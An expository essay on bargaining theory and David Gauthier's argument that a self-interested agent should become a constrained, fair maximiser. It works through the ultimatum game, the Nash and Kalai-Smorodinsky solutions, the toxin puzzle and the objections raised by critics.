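# Should a self-interested agent turn itself into a fair one? Fairness as a commitment, and the regress of deciding what is fair

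## Dividing a gain, and what it means to become a fair agent

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with gains people can make only by agreeing. A buyer and a seller, or a firm and a union, are usually better off with a deal than without one. But many deals would leave both sides better off, and some suit one side much better than the other. Theorists try to work out which deal self-interested parties will reach, and sometimes which one they ought to reach.

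The simplest example is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split 100 units of money. The other, the responder, either accepts, and both collect their shares, or refuses, and both get nothing. They play once and never meet again. If the proposer offers 1, a responder who cares only about money accepts, because 1 is more than 0. A proposer who knows this has no reason to offer more. If the proposer knew instead that the responder would refuse anything below 50, the best offer would be 50, and this responder would get fifty times as much as one who always takes the option that pays more.

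### Surplus, disagreement and equilibrium

The online article *Ultimatum Game* sets the same problem in a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to $3,000. This total is the surplus, which is what the parties can gain together beyond what each gets without agreement. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get if they fail to agree, here a gain of 0 for each. If the buyer credibly refuses to go above $5,300, the seller can take a tenth of the surplus or nothing, like a responder offered 10 out of 100.

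The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses. Every price between $5,000 and $8,000 lies on it. A sale in which the buyer and seller also paid a pointless $500 fee would not, since both could do better by skipping the fee and sharing the savings. Choosing an outcome on the frontier therefore avoids waste, but it doesn't settle how to divide the gain.

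A Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player would gain by switching alone, doesn't settle the quarrel either. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) explains that the ultimatum game has an equilibrium wherever the proposer offers exactly the least that the responder would accept, so an even split and a split of 99 to 1 can both be equilibria. Game theorists usually narrow these down by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. Once an offer is on the table, refusing it only costs the responder money, so a threat to refuse is not credible, and only the smallest possible offer remains. This argument assumes that the responder will decide afresh at that point, considering only what can still be won. A responder who could commit beforehand to refusing low offers, and let the proposer know it, would get better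 offers.

Real people don't play this way. In the meta-analyses that Schank and Miller summarise, proposers offer 41.5 percent on average, and responders would on average settle for 27.1 percent, yet they still turn down 16 percent of offers. The most common offer is half. A proposer need not be kind to offer that much. *Ultimatum Game* reproduces acceptance rates from one experiment with $10 at stake: responders took an offer of $5 in 96 percent of cases, $4 in 79 percent and $1 in only 20 percent. A proposer facing those responders would earn $4.80 on average by offering $5, against $4.74 by offering $4 and $1.80 by offering $1, so a purely selfish proposer who knew these rates would choose the even split.

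In the Nash demand game, both parties name a share at the same time. If the claims add up to no more than the total, each party gets what it claimed. Otherwise both get nothing. If the total is 100, claims of 75 and 25 form a Nash equilibrium, because either party would get nothing by asking for more and would get less by asking for less. The same is true of 60 and 40, or any other pair that adds up to exactly 100. Even two claims of 100 form an equilibrium, though both parties get nothing, because neither can gain by changing only its own claim. There is no last mover, so backward induction can't rule out any of these equilibria.

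### Payoffs without a common scale

Splitting the money equally looks like the natural solution to both games, though less so when the parties value it differently. Fifty dollars may decide whether one of them eats this week and make no difference to the other. Bargaining theorists therefore work with utility, a number that records how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. They measure that strength by the gambles the person would accept. If Anna is bargaining with Ben, for example, we can set her utility at 0 for no agreement and 10 for her favourite agreement. Another agreement has utility 5 for her if she finds it exactly as good as a coin toss between those two outcomes.

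Anna's preferences fix her utilities only up to a choice of zero and a choice of unit, a property that Nash (1950) built into the theory from the start in *The Bargaining Problem*. If all of Anna's utilities are multiplied by seven, they describe the same preferences, since she would accept and refuse the same gambles. Nash set both parties' zero at the disagreement point, but each party's unit remains arbitrary. An agreement that gives Anna 6 and Ben 6 therefore does not show that they have gained equally. "Split the utility evenly" has no meaning without a way to convert one person's units into the other's.

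### Three solutions to one problem

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem. A small example shows how the main ones differ. Suppose Anna and Ben can sign any one of three contracts, worth (0, 10), (8, 6) and (10, 0), with Anna's utility listed first. If they sign nothing, they get (0, 0). They may also agree to draw lots between contracts, and a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, so the Pareto frontier consists of two straight lines, one from (0, 10) to (8, 6) and the other from (8, 6) to (10, 0).

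The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two gains, which here is (8, 6). Along the frontier from Ben's favourite contract to Anna's, the product rises from 0 to 42 at (6, 7) and 48 at the corner (8, 6), then falls to 27 at (9, 3) and back to 0.

Why multiply? Nash did not begin with the product. He began with conditions that a solution should meet and proved that only this rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives them their usual names:

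- Pareto optimality: the outcome lies on the frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same when the parties trade places, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit of somebody's utility does not change which agreement the rule selects.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable, but the one the parties would have chosen is still there, they should still choose it.

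We can apply the proof to the example by measuring Anna's utility in units of 8 and Ben's in units of 6, so that the contract (8, 6) becomes (1, 1). In these units, no available agreement has payoffs that add up to more than 2. If we enlarge the problem to include every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less, it becomes symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality together make (1, 1) its outcome. Removing the added agreements returns us to Anna and Ben's actual problem. Since (1, 1) is still available, it remains the outcome by contraction independence. By scale invariance, the outcome in the original units is (8, 6).

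In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash described two approaches, one based on axioms and the other on a model of the negotiation itself. The demand game belongs to the second. Kıbrıs describes how Nash added a little uncertainty to its rules, so that parties whose claims are incompatible fall back to disagreement only with some probability and otherwise get what they asked for. As the probability of disagreement approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the outcome with the largest product.

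Contraction independence is the condition that people dispute. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a different set of axioms and got a different rule. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. Anna and Ben could each get at most 10, so their payoffs must be equal, and the highest equal point on the frontier is (6.67, 6.67), two-thirds of the best for each. They can reach it by a lottery with a five-in-six chance of the contract (8, 6) and a one-in-six chance of (0, 10).

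Kalai and Smorodinsky replace contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not lose when new agreements become available and the other side's best possible payoff stays the same. The Nash solution violates this axiom. Suppose Anna and Ben discover a fourth contract, worth (10, 5), which leaves each party's best possible payoff unchanged. The product of its payoffs is 50, which beats the previous maximum of 48, so the Nash solution moves to the new contract and Ben's payoff falls from 6 to 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at (6.67, 6.67).

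The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has its own weakness, though. If we remove every agreement in the three-contract example that gives Ben more than 8, the Nash solution stays the same. But Ben's best possible payoff falls to 8, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (7.69, 6.15). Ben loses half a unit even though neither rule would have selected any of the removed agreements.

The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. In the example it coincides with Kalai and Smorodinsky's, at (6.67, 6.67), but only because both parties' best payoffs are 10. Doubling all of Anna's numbers leaves her preferences unchanged, but the contracts are then worth (0, 10), (16, 6) and (20, 0). The egalitarian solution becomes (8, 8), which is (4, 8) in the old units, so the rescaling alone cuts Anna's payoff by more than a third.

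| Solution | What it selects | In the example | After doubling Anna's unit, converted back | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | (8, 6) | (8, 6) | Individual monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each side's best possible gain | (6.67, 6.67) | (6.67, 6.67) | Contraction independence |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | (6.67, 6.67) | (4, 8) | Scale invariance |

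Someone who uses the egalitarian rule must therefore believe that one unit for Anna is comparable to one unit for Ben. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, proved that under axioms he considered plausible, bargainers must be making such comparisons. The rule's advantage is that no party ever loses when more agreements become available, even if anyone's best possible payoff changes.

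The choice of rule doesn't matter when the parties are dividing money, each party values every extra dollar the same, and a dollar to one counts as much as a dollar to the other. All three solutions then give each side half the surplus.

It is a separate question how far these solutions are fair. Nash wrote of "fair bargains", but he read the symmetry condition as equality of bargaining skill, and Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining rule can serve either as a prediction of what negotiators will do or as advice to an arbitrator. Some features seem better suited to prediction. If Ben could count on 4 without any agreement, the Nash solution would shift from (8, 6) to (6, 7), purely because Ben has less to fear from failure. Both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also give less to a party that dislikes risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country joining the European Union and negotiating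 the tariff it may charge on imports from the Union, on a scale from 0 to 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. Both rules set the tariff at 0.5 when neither side minds risk, but if the country is risk-averse, the Nash solution lowers it to 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to 0.38, so the country has a reason to hide its risk aversion.

Anna and Ben have a disagreement that more mathematics won't remove. Nash's rule gives Anna 8 and Ben 6, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives them 6.67 each, so each can cite a theorem for the rule that gives them more. Nalebuff (2019) expects negotiators to do this, having met it in a real dispute over how to share a $5 million saving with a partner 2,000 times the size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) concludes that no single solution is clearly best, because each satisfies some attractive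 conditions but violates others. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) applies a more practical test, asking which norm a society could most easily sustain when people can break it at a cost. The answer is Nash's rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions about technology.

### Four ways of being fair

"Becoming fair" could mean several things, and the puzzle of the ultimatum game arises for only some of them.

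An agent may value fairness as an end in itself. In an example from the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Claudia and Laura have exchanged promises, and Claudia has already kept hers. Laura gets 2 by keeping her own promise and 3 by breaking it, so self-interest favours breaking it. But if breaking it would also cause Laura guilt worth more than 1, keeping it is what she most wants to do. Similarly, a responder who detests unfair splits makes no sacrifice by refusing 1 out of 100. An agent with fair preferences doesn't need to change how it decides, because ordinary maximising already leads it to act fairly.

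An agent may also act fairly because it benefits from doing so this time. The selfish proposer offers $5 for fear of refusal, and a trader may keep a bargain to protect a reputation. The proposer would stop acting fairly if it no longer feared refusal, and the trader would stop if no one were watching.

To commit is to give up, in advance and credibly, the freedom to choose otherwise later. Suppose a responder deposits 60 with a friend, who will keep the money if the responder ever accepts less than 50. Accepting an offer of 1 would now mean a net loss of 59, so the responder will refuse, and a proposer who knows about the deposit will offer 50. The economist Thomas Schelling made famous the idea that people can change what others do by limiting their own options. The arrangement changes the responder's situation, and only in the cases it covers, but not the responder's preferences or way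 of reasoning.

Finally, an agent may modify itself by rewriting its decision procedure, the method by which it gets from what it wants and believes to what it does. The agent still cares only about its own payoff, but it no longer picks whichever available act brings the most. It claims a fair share and refuses anything less, even when refusing lowers its payoff. An agent that decides this way is a fair agent in the sense used here, and the philosopher David Gauthier's theory of morality is the best-known argument for becoming one. Self-modification is a sweeping kind of commitment, because the new procedure also governs situations that nobody foresaw when adopting it.

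One case shows how the four agents differ. A stranger offers 1 out of 100, once, with nobody watching. The agent that values fairness refuses and is content. The agent that is fair when fairness benefits it accepts. The agent with the deposit refuses if the deposit covers this case, because accepting would be expensive. The agent with the rewritten procedure refuses even though accepting would leave it better off by its own standards and nothing external prevents it from accepting. Only this last refusal needs defending, and it is hard to identify in the laboratory. *Ultimatum Game* cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders accepted $2 out of $10 far more often when they knew that the rules kept the proposer from offering more. A dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain this, since the split is the same either way. A dislike of being exploited could explain it,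 but so could a procedure for refusing people who might have offered more, and the two produce the same behaviour.

An agent that cares only about its own payoff must therefore decide whether to stay flexible, making the best reply to whatever the other side has settled on, or turn itself into a fair agent. If it turns, it must also decide which standard of fairness to adopt, given that Anna does better under Nash's rule and Ben under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Both decisions threaten to lead to an endless regress. Anna and Ben could look for a fair way to choose between their standards, but they may disagree about that too, and then they need a fair way to choose the way of choosing. The other regress is about time. An agent that works out what is fair before committing itself may find that the other side has meanwhile committed to something greedy, while an agent that commits at once may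 bind itself to a standard that a little thought would have shown to be bad. Deciding how long to think is therefore a move in the game, and so is any thinking that goes into that decision.

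## The argument that a self-interested agent should become fair

If Anna and Ben sign a contract, each might still gain by breaking it. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) recounts how Thomas Hobbes gave this worry to a character he called the Foole, whose objection he rejects in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*. The Foole understands why people make agreements but not why they should keep one when they would gain more by breaking it. More than three centuries later, Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to answer the Foole by appealing to self-interest, without relying on police, reputation or sympathy.

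The test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people who will never meet again have agreed to cooperate, and each now decides alone whether to keep the agreement. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, a person who cheats while the partner keeps the agreement gets 1, and the partner gets 0. If both keep it, each gets 2/3, and if both cheat, each gets 1/3. Each person does better by cheating whatever the partner does, getting 1 instead of 2/3 if the partner keeps the agreement and 1/3 instead of 0 if the partner cheats. But if both cheat for this reason, each gets half of what they would have had if both had kept the agreement.

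### Two kinds of maximiser

Gauthier compares two dispositions, which are settled ways of choosing that an agent has before it meets a particular partner. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the highest expected payoff. The flexible agent, who accepts 1 out of 100 in the ultimatum game, is a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser also cares only about its own payoff, but it will do its part in a joint plan on two conditions. The plan must give the agent a roughly fair share if everyone follows it, and the agent must expect to do better by cooperating than if nobody cooperated.

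Under the second condition, a constrained maximiser compares its expected payoff from cooperating with what everyone gets when nobody cooperates, rather than with what it could get by cheating. Suppose it thinks its partner is 90 percent likely to cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 0.6 on average, and cheating about 0.93. A straightforward maximiser would cheat, but the constrained maximiser cooperates because 0.6 is more than the 1/3 that everyone gets when nobody cooperates. If it thinks the partner is less than 50 percent likely to cooperate, its expected payoff from cooperating falls below 1/3, and it cheats.

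Gauthier argues that choosing a disposition is a choice like any other, and that a straightforward maximiser, which cares only about its own payoff, can make it on purely selfish grounds. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, quotes the simplest version of the argument, in which an agent chooses its disposition before any occasion to cooperate has arisen, and everyone can see how everyone else decides. If the agent remains a straightforward maximiser, nobody will cooperate with it, and it gets 1/3 from every encounter. If it becomes a constrained maximiser, it gets 2/3 from others of its kind and still gets 1/3 from the rest. Even if only a tenth of the population are constrained maximisers, it then averages about 0.37, so a straightforward maximiser would choose to become a constrained one for its own benefit.

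The argument needs several premises:

1. Agents can change how they decide, and the change lasts.
2. Mutual cooperation is better for each party than mutual cheating.
3. Other people can tell, well enough, how an agent decides.
4. Enough of those other people are constrained maximisers themselves.
5. The best disposition to have is the one with the highest expected payoff.
6. If a disposition is rational to have, then the acts it leads to are rational too.

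### How visible a disposition has to be

Nobody can see perfectly how other people decide, so Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes get them wrong. This makes being constrained risky, because a constrained maximiser may now trust a cheat.

To derive when constrained maximisation has a higher expected payoff than straightforward maximisation, let u″ be the payoff from mutual cooperation and u′ the payoff from mutual cheating. As before, exploiting a partner yields 1 and being exploited yields 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. Otherwise both cheat and get u′. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it mistakenly cooperates with probability q and gets 0. Otherwise it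 cheats and gets u′.

A constrained maximiser can therefore expect

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′,

which is the payoff without any cooperation, plus the gains from recognising its own kind, minus the losses to cheats. A straightforward maximiser can expect

u′ + rq(1 − u′),

because it does better than u′ only when it fools somebody. The first amount is larger than the second when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

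The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by fooling someone with what two honest partners gain by cooperating. The second adds what constrained maximisers lose to cheats, and it grows with the number of cheats per constrained maximiser. With payoffs of 1/3 and 2/3, the right-hand side reduces to 1 + 1/r. Recognition must then be more than three times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than 11 times as likely if only a tenth is.

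Suppose constrained maximisers make up half the population, recognise each other in two-thirds of their meetings and are exploited in a fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximisers. The ratio of these two rates is 3.33, just over the required 3, and constrained maximisers earn about 0.411 on average, against 0.400 for straightforward ones. This small advantage would disappear if the gain from cooperation shrank so that mutual cooperation were worth only 1/2, because the required ratio would double to 6.

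When two constrained maximisers meet, one may recognise the other and cooperate while the second fails to recognise the first and cheats in self-defence, so a mistake doesn't always leave both with u′. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for this accidental exploitation. With the payoffs used here, such accidents do no harm on average, because one party gets 1 and the other 0, and the average of 1/2 is better than the 1/3 each would get if both cheated.

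A more serious problem is that the formula takes r as given. Gauthier insists that people deciding whether to cooperate must consider what others, who are reasoning about them in turn, will decide. But in Gauthier's argument about dispositions, as Mintoff objects, each agent treats everyone else's disposition as fixed. Gauthier could reply that nobody literally chooses a disposition, since he calls the choice a "heuristic device" for showing which disposition is best to have. Mintoff thinks the inconsistency would remain, because how good a disposition is to have depends on the dispositions of others. Franssen similarly concludes that the argument arguably works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

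How much damage this does depends on how visible people's dispositions are. If everyone can see everyone else's, a constrained maximiser does at least as well as a straightforward one whatever the others choose. If dispositions are only partly visible, the agent has to guess how many others are constrained. In the example with recognition in two-thirds of meetings and exploitation in a fifth, constraint is the better choice only if more than three-sevenths of the population is constrained. A population of constrained maximisers is then stable, as Gauthier claims, but so is a population of straightforward maximisers, because anyone who becomes constrained alone will do worse. His argument therefore gives people a reason to stay constrained among others who are, but not to be the first to become constrained.

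### From cooperation to fairness

So far the argument supports keeping agreements, which is not enough for fairness, because an agent could keep every agreement it makes and still accept terrible terms. Gauthier calls an agent broadly compliant if it will cooperate on any terms that are better for it than no deal, and narrowly compliant if it will cooperate only on terms that are fair or nearly so. The fair agent in the ultimatum game is narrowly compliant, and Gauthier needs a separate argument for becoming that kind of agent.

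Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, lays out that argument. If it were rational to be broadly compliant, it would also be rational for others to insist on most of the gains, since they would get them. The contracts are worth (0, 10), (8, 6) and (10, 0) to Anna and Ben respectively. If Ben is broadly compliant, Anna can insist on a lottery with a 95 percent chance of (10, 0) and a 5 percent chance of (8, 6), which is worth 9.9 to her and 0.3 to him. He will agree because 0.3 is more than nothing. If he is narrowly compliant and she knows it, the demand gets her nothing, so she has no reason to make it.

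Ben now needs a standard for deciding what to refuse. Gauthier's is minimax relative concession, which with two parties gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Each party starts by claiming its best possible payoff. These claims are normally incompatible, so at least one party must concede something. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up, and the rule is to choose the agreement that makes the largest such fraction as small as possible.

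Anna and Ben can each claim 10. At (8, 6), Anna gives up 20% of her claim and Ben gives up 40% of his. At (6.67, 6.67), each gives up a third. The largest concession is smaller at the second point, so that is the fair outcome. Gauthier also imagines bargaining between equally rational people, none of whom can expect another to make a concession they would refuse in that person's position. If Anna proposes (8, 6), Ben can object that he would give up twice as large a fraction of his claim as she would, when another agreement requires nobody to give up more than a third.

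Koons suggests a different reason for the rule, which is that it makes cooperation more stable. People leave a cooperative arrangement when it does too little for them, and it is hard to predict how much cheating each will have to put up with. An arrangement that makes the smallest relative benefit as large as possible gives its least favoured member the best reason to stay.

The words "or nearly so" matter because they let a fair agent accept less than its fair share. In the definition that Mintoff quotes, the agent's expected payoff need only "approach" what minimax relative concession would give it. If Ben treats 90 percent of his fair share of 6.67 as near enough, he will accept 6. He will therefore sign (8, 6), the contract that Nash's rule would have given Anna. A partner who knows the least a fair agent will accept will offer only that much.

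Parties can also change what counts as fair by regrouping before they bargain. In one of Koons's examples, minimax relative concession selects a scheme that gives each of three people 2, half the most each can reasonably claim. But the first two could get 1 each by cooperating without the third. If they form a bloc before the talks begin, that 1 becomes their starting point, their highest claims rise from 4 to 5, and the rule favours a scheme that gives them 3 each and the third person 1.5. All three may comply fully with the rule, yet Koons regards the case as a model of the tyranny of the majority.

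### Who pays for refusing?

Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a gap in the argument for narrow compliance. Refusing unfair offers deters people from making them, which benefits everyone, but only those who refuse lose out. In a large population, one person's refusals hardly affect how many greedy people there are, so that person would do better to accept whatever is on offer and let others do the deterring. Koons, who reports the objection, describes the broadly compliant as free riders.

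He illustrates it with three people, each of whom can be unjust (willing to cooperate only for most of the gains), narrow or broad. If all three are narrow, each gets 5 from fair cooperation. If one is unjust and the other two are narrow, the unjust one gets 0 and the others get 2 each from dealing with one another. If a narrow agent then turns broad, it gets 3, because it can also accept the poor deal that the unjust one offers. An agent never does worse by turning broad and sometimes does better. Once the others are broad, however, an agent can get 6 by becoming unjust, and the population can end up with one broad agent getting 1 and two unjust agents getting 4 each, which leaves everyone worse off than when all three were narrow.

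Koons's repair is for fair agents to refuse to cooperate with the free riders too. A recursively narrow agent cooperates only on fair terms and only with other recursively narrow agents. This definition avoids circularity because it can be built up as a series of standards. The first is ordinary narrow compliance. To meet the second, an agent must deal fairly and only with agents who meet the first. To meet the third, it must deal fairly and only with agents who meet the second, and so on. A recursively narrow agent meets every standard in the series. If one of three such agents turns broad, its payoff falls from 5 to 0 because the other two stop cooperating with it, so universal fairness is now properly stable. The outcome with two unjust agents and one broad agent also remains stable, so the repair doesn't create a fair society where there isn't one already.

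It also makes the visibility premise much harder to satisfy. Ben would need to know whether Anna deals fairly, whether she turns away people who put up with unfairness, whether she turns away people who fail to turn those people away, and so on. The philosopher Peter Danielson defended a disposition that Koons identifies with the second step. This disposition is easier to recognise, but Koons argues that it is unstable, because agents at the second step still cooperate with those at the first, who can therefore leave it to others to discourage broad compliance.

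Danielson also objected that Gauthier considered too few dispositions. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates only when this is necessary to get its partner to cooperate. It cooperates with constrained maximisers, because they would otherwise refuse to cooperate with it, but it cheats anyone who cooperates unconditionally. A constrained maximiser gets 2/3 from an unconditional cooperator, while a reciprocal cooperator gets 1. The two do equally well against everyone else, so if anyone in the population cooperates unconditionally, a self-interested agent that can choose its disposition should choose Danielson's.

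The best reply is that the advantage may not last. Unconditional cooperators do so badly that those who can change will start to impose conditions, and once they have all done so, the two dispositions lead to the same behaviour. Other agents could also refuse to deal with anyone who exploits the trusting, much as Koons's agents refuse to deal with free riders. But some people are trusting because they can't tell whom to trust, and they will stay that way. If nobody else refuses to deal with those who cheat them, self-interest recommends cheating them, and Gauthier's argument supports fairness only towards people who are able to refuse to cooperate.

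The same limit appears when one party is much stronger. Suppose a landowner can seize 7 from a neighbour by force but could get at most 6 from any fair trade. The landowner then gains nothing by cooperating, and no amount of visibility will make constraint worthwhile. Gauthier tries to rule this out by measuring gains from a starting point without coercion, modelled on John Locke's state of nature rather than Hobbes's. Koons considers a self-interested defence of that choice. If people measured gains from what each could get by force, everyone would have a reason to invest in force. In his example, two people who both do this get 2 each instead of 3, so both would prefer a standard that ignores gains made by force.

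But Koons points out a flaw in this defence. A society could base fair shares on what each person *would* win in a fight, given their natural strength, and ignore what they had spent on weapons. Nobody would then have a reason to arm, and the strong would still get more. Avoiding waste is therefore not enough to justify Gauthier's starting point, and a strong agent that accepts that starting point gives up something the argument has not shown it must give up.

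### Recognising a fair agent, and faking one

Even with perfect visibility, two constrained maximisers may fail to cooperate. Each cooperates if it expects the other to, and each can see that the other has this disposition. They could both cooperate, but they could also both cheat if neither expects the other to cooperate. Mintoff credits this objection to several critics, among them the philosopher Holly Smith. The obvious fix is to define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with exactly those they believe to be constrained maximisers, but this is circular, as Smith pointed out about a similar proposal by Danielson. Somebody who doesn't yet know what a constrained maximiser is can't use the definition to identify one.

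To avoid defining constrained maximisation in terms of itself, Richmond Campbell suggests asking what an agent would do if it moved second and had already seen its partner cooperate. A straightforward maximiser would cheat, and a constrained maximiser would cooperate. We can then define a constrained maximiser as someone who would return cooperation when moving second, and who cooperates in the ordinary game with exactly those who would also return it. This definition isn't circular, because what someone would do after seeing a partner cooperate doesn't depend on what they think the partner expects. But it requires people to be able to tell how a stranger would behave in a situation that may never arise.

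A selfish agent would most like to seem constrained without being so, and the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord made this kind of deception central to his criticism of Gauthier. The formula can be used to work out how often a cheat must fool others to do better than a constrained maximiser. In the mixed population described earlier, constrained maximisers earn 0.411, while the average cheat fools them a fifth of the time and earns 0.400. A cheat who fooled them a quarter of the time would earn about 0.417, and so would do better to go on cheating. Whether an agent has a reason to become fair therefore depends partly on how well it can deceive others.

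Gauthier can answer that constrained maximisers have every reason to get better at spotting cheats, and that keeping up a pretence is itself a burden. Fewer people would then gain from deception, but some still would, and cheats have as much reason to get better at deceiving as their victims have to get better at spotting them.

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects to the premise, which he calls the transparent disposition fallacy. He argues that if players can bind themselves to a disposition and show it to others before they play, they are playing a larger game than the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the extra move is what makes cooperation rational. Anyone who uses the larger game has to explain how players can make that move, because in ordinary life cheats can also say that they are trustworthy.

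One answer is to include visibility in the model and work out how much of it cooperation needs, as *Translucent Players* (2014) does. Game theorists usually assume that if a player who intends to cooperate switches to cheating at the last moment, the player's beliefs about what others will do stay the same. In the translucent model, those beliefs may change, because the others might notice the switch and respond. Suppose Anna and Ben are playing the dilemma and both intend to cooperate. If Anna switched to cheating, Ben would notice with some probability and cheat in return. If that probability is one half, cheating gives her 2/3 on average, the same as cooperating. If it is higher, she does better to cooperate.

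This meets Binmore's demand that the extra ingredient be stated openly, but it changes the conclusion. Anna cooperates here because she expects to benefit, and she can remain a straightforward maximiser. An agent whose intentions are visible when it acts may not need to modify itself.

In 1987 the economist Robert Frank offered a different account of visibility, based on emotion. A person who would feel bad enough about cheating has no wish to cheat, even when nobody would find out. Emotions also tend to show in a blush or a tone of voice, which are hard to fake or suppress. Others can therefore recognise someone with a conscience as a good partner and offer them business they wouldn't offer a purely calculating person. Having feelings that sometimes make a person act against their material interest may therefore leave them better off overall.

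Frank allowed for imperfect signs and for the effort of reading them. In a simple version of his model, honest partners get 4 each, cheats who meet each other get 2 each, and a cheat who meets an honest person gets 6 and leaves the victim with 0. An honest person can give up 1 to check potential partners and be sure of finding another honest one, which leaves 3. When cheats are common, honest people check and earn 3, while the cheats are left with one another and earn 2, so honesty spreads. Once more than three-quarters of the population is honest, trusting a random partner brings more than 3 on average, so honest people stop checking. Cheats then earn more than honest people, and their numbers grow until checking is worthwhile again. The population settles at three-quarters honest people and one-quarter cheats.

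Frank's model gives a reason why visible honesty could survive among people who can fake it, which is the strongest reply to both Sayre-McCord and Binmore. It doesn't show that everyone should become honest, since cheats persist in the model indefinitely. It also describes a different kind of agent from Gauthier's. Frank's honest people are like Laura with her promise, while a constrained maximiser may feel no guilt. It is supposed to keep its side even when it knows that its partner has already cooperated and that nobody will ever find out. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* separates two steps in Gauthier's reasoning, that it is rational to acquire this disposition and that it is then rational to act on it. The arguments in this section for becoming fair support only the first step.

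## Whether a commitment worth making is rational to carry out

Suppose Ben has become a fair agent because it benefits him. Proposers who know that he refuses anything below 50 offer him 50. Then a proposer who has misjudged him offers 1. They will never meet again and nobody else will hear about it, so refusing can't deter anyone and loses him 1. The last premise of Gauthier's argument is that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts it leads to are rational too, which implies that Ben should refuse. The alternative is that Ben was right to become someone who refuses, but would be making a mistake if he refused.

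### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a version of the problem without bargaining. Suppose a billionaire offers Anna a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will reach her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is free to change her mind after that.

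Anna would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But she knows that by the afternoon, drinking will only make her ill. She therefore expects not to drink, and someone who already plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. The contract also forbids outside help, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a killer to punish her for not drinking.

Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. An intention has to be based on reasons for the act, and the prize gives Anna a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that most philosophers agree an ordinary rational agent couldn't form this intention just by deciding to.

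Ben has the same difficulty. He benefits when others see that he is disposed to refuse, but he never benefits from refusing. If he thinks it would be irrational to refuse an offer of 1, he can't simply resolve to refuse, and a proposer who can read his intentions will offer him 1.

### Gauthier's second thoughts

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that Anna can form the intention, because drinking would be rational. His main example is a farmer whose crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour will help with the harvest if the farmer sincerely assures him of help in return, and both would gain. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once he has had the neighbour's help, returning it would mean work with no benefit to him. If he judges each act only by its consequences from then on, he knows that he won't return the help. He therefore can't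 give a sincere assurance, and has to harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it makes possible, including the assurances it lets an agent give.

He had once thought that this made it rational to carry out any commitment that was worth making. In 1994 he added a condition. When the time comes, the agent should carry out the commitment only if it expects its life to go at least as well as it would have if it had never made one. The farmer passes this test, because exchanging help is better than harvesting alone. Anna passes too, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Even a buyer who rashly offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 must pay, provided it is worth $100 to him.

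Ben fails the test. He gets 0 if he refuses, but if he had never become a fair agent, the proposer would have offered him 1 and he would have taken it. Gauthier reaches the same result for threats in general, by which he means commitments to do something that would hurt both sides. Unlike assurances, people make threats hoping never to have to carry them out. Ben's commitment to refuse is a threat in this sense, and a low offer means it has failed. The revised test therefore supports keeping fair agreements, but it doesn't support refusing unfair offers if Ben considers each offer separately.

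Gauthier partly answers this problem by considering policies. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one price-cutter and still be better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliation. Suppose Ben plays the ultimatum game ten times, and the rules forbid offers below 1 percent. Nine proposers offer him 50 because of his policy of refusing low offers, and the tenth offers 1. If he refuses, he ends up with 450. Without the policy he would have had 10, so by this reasoning he should refuse.

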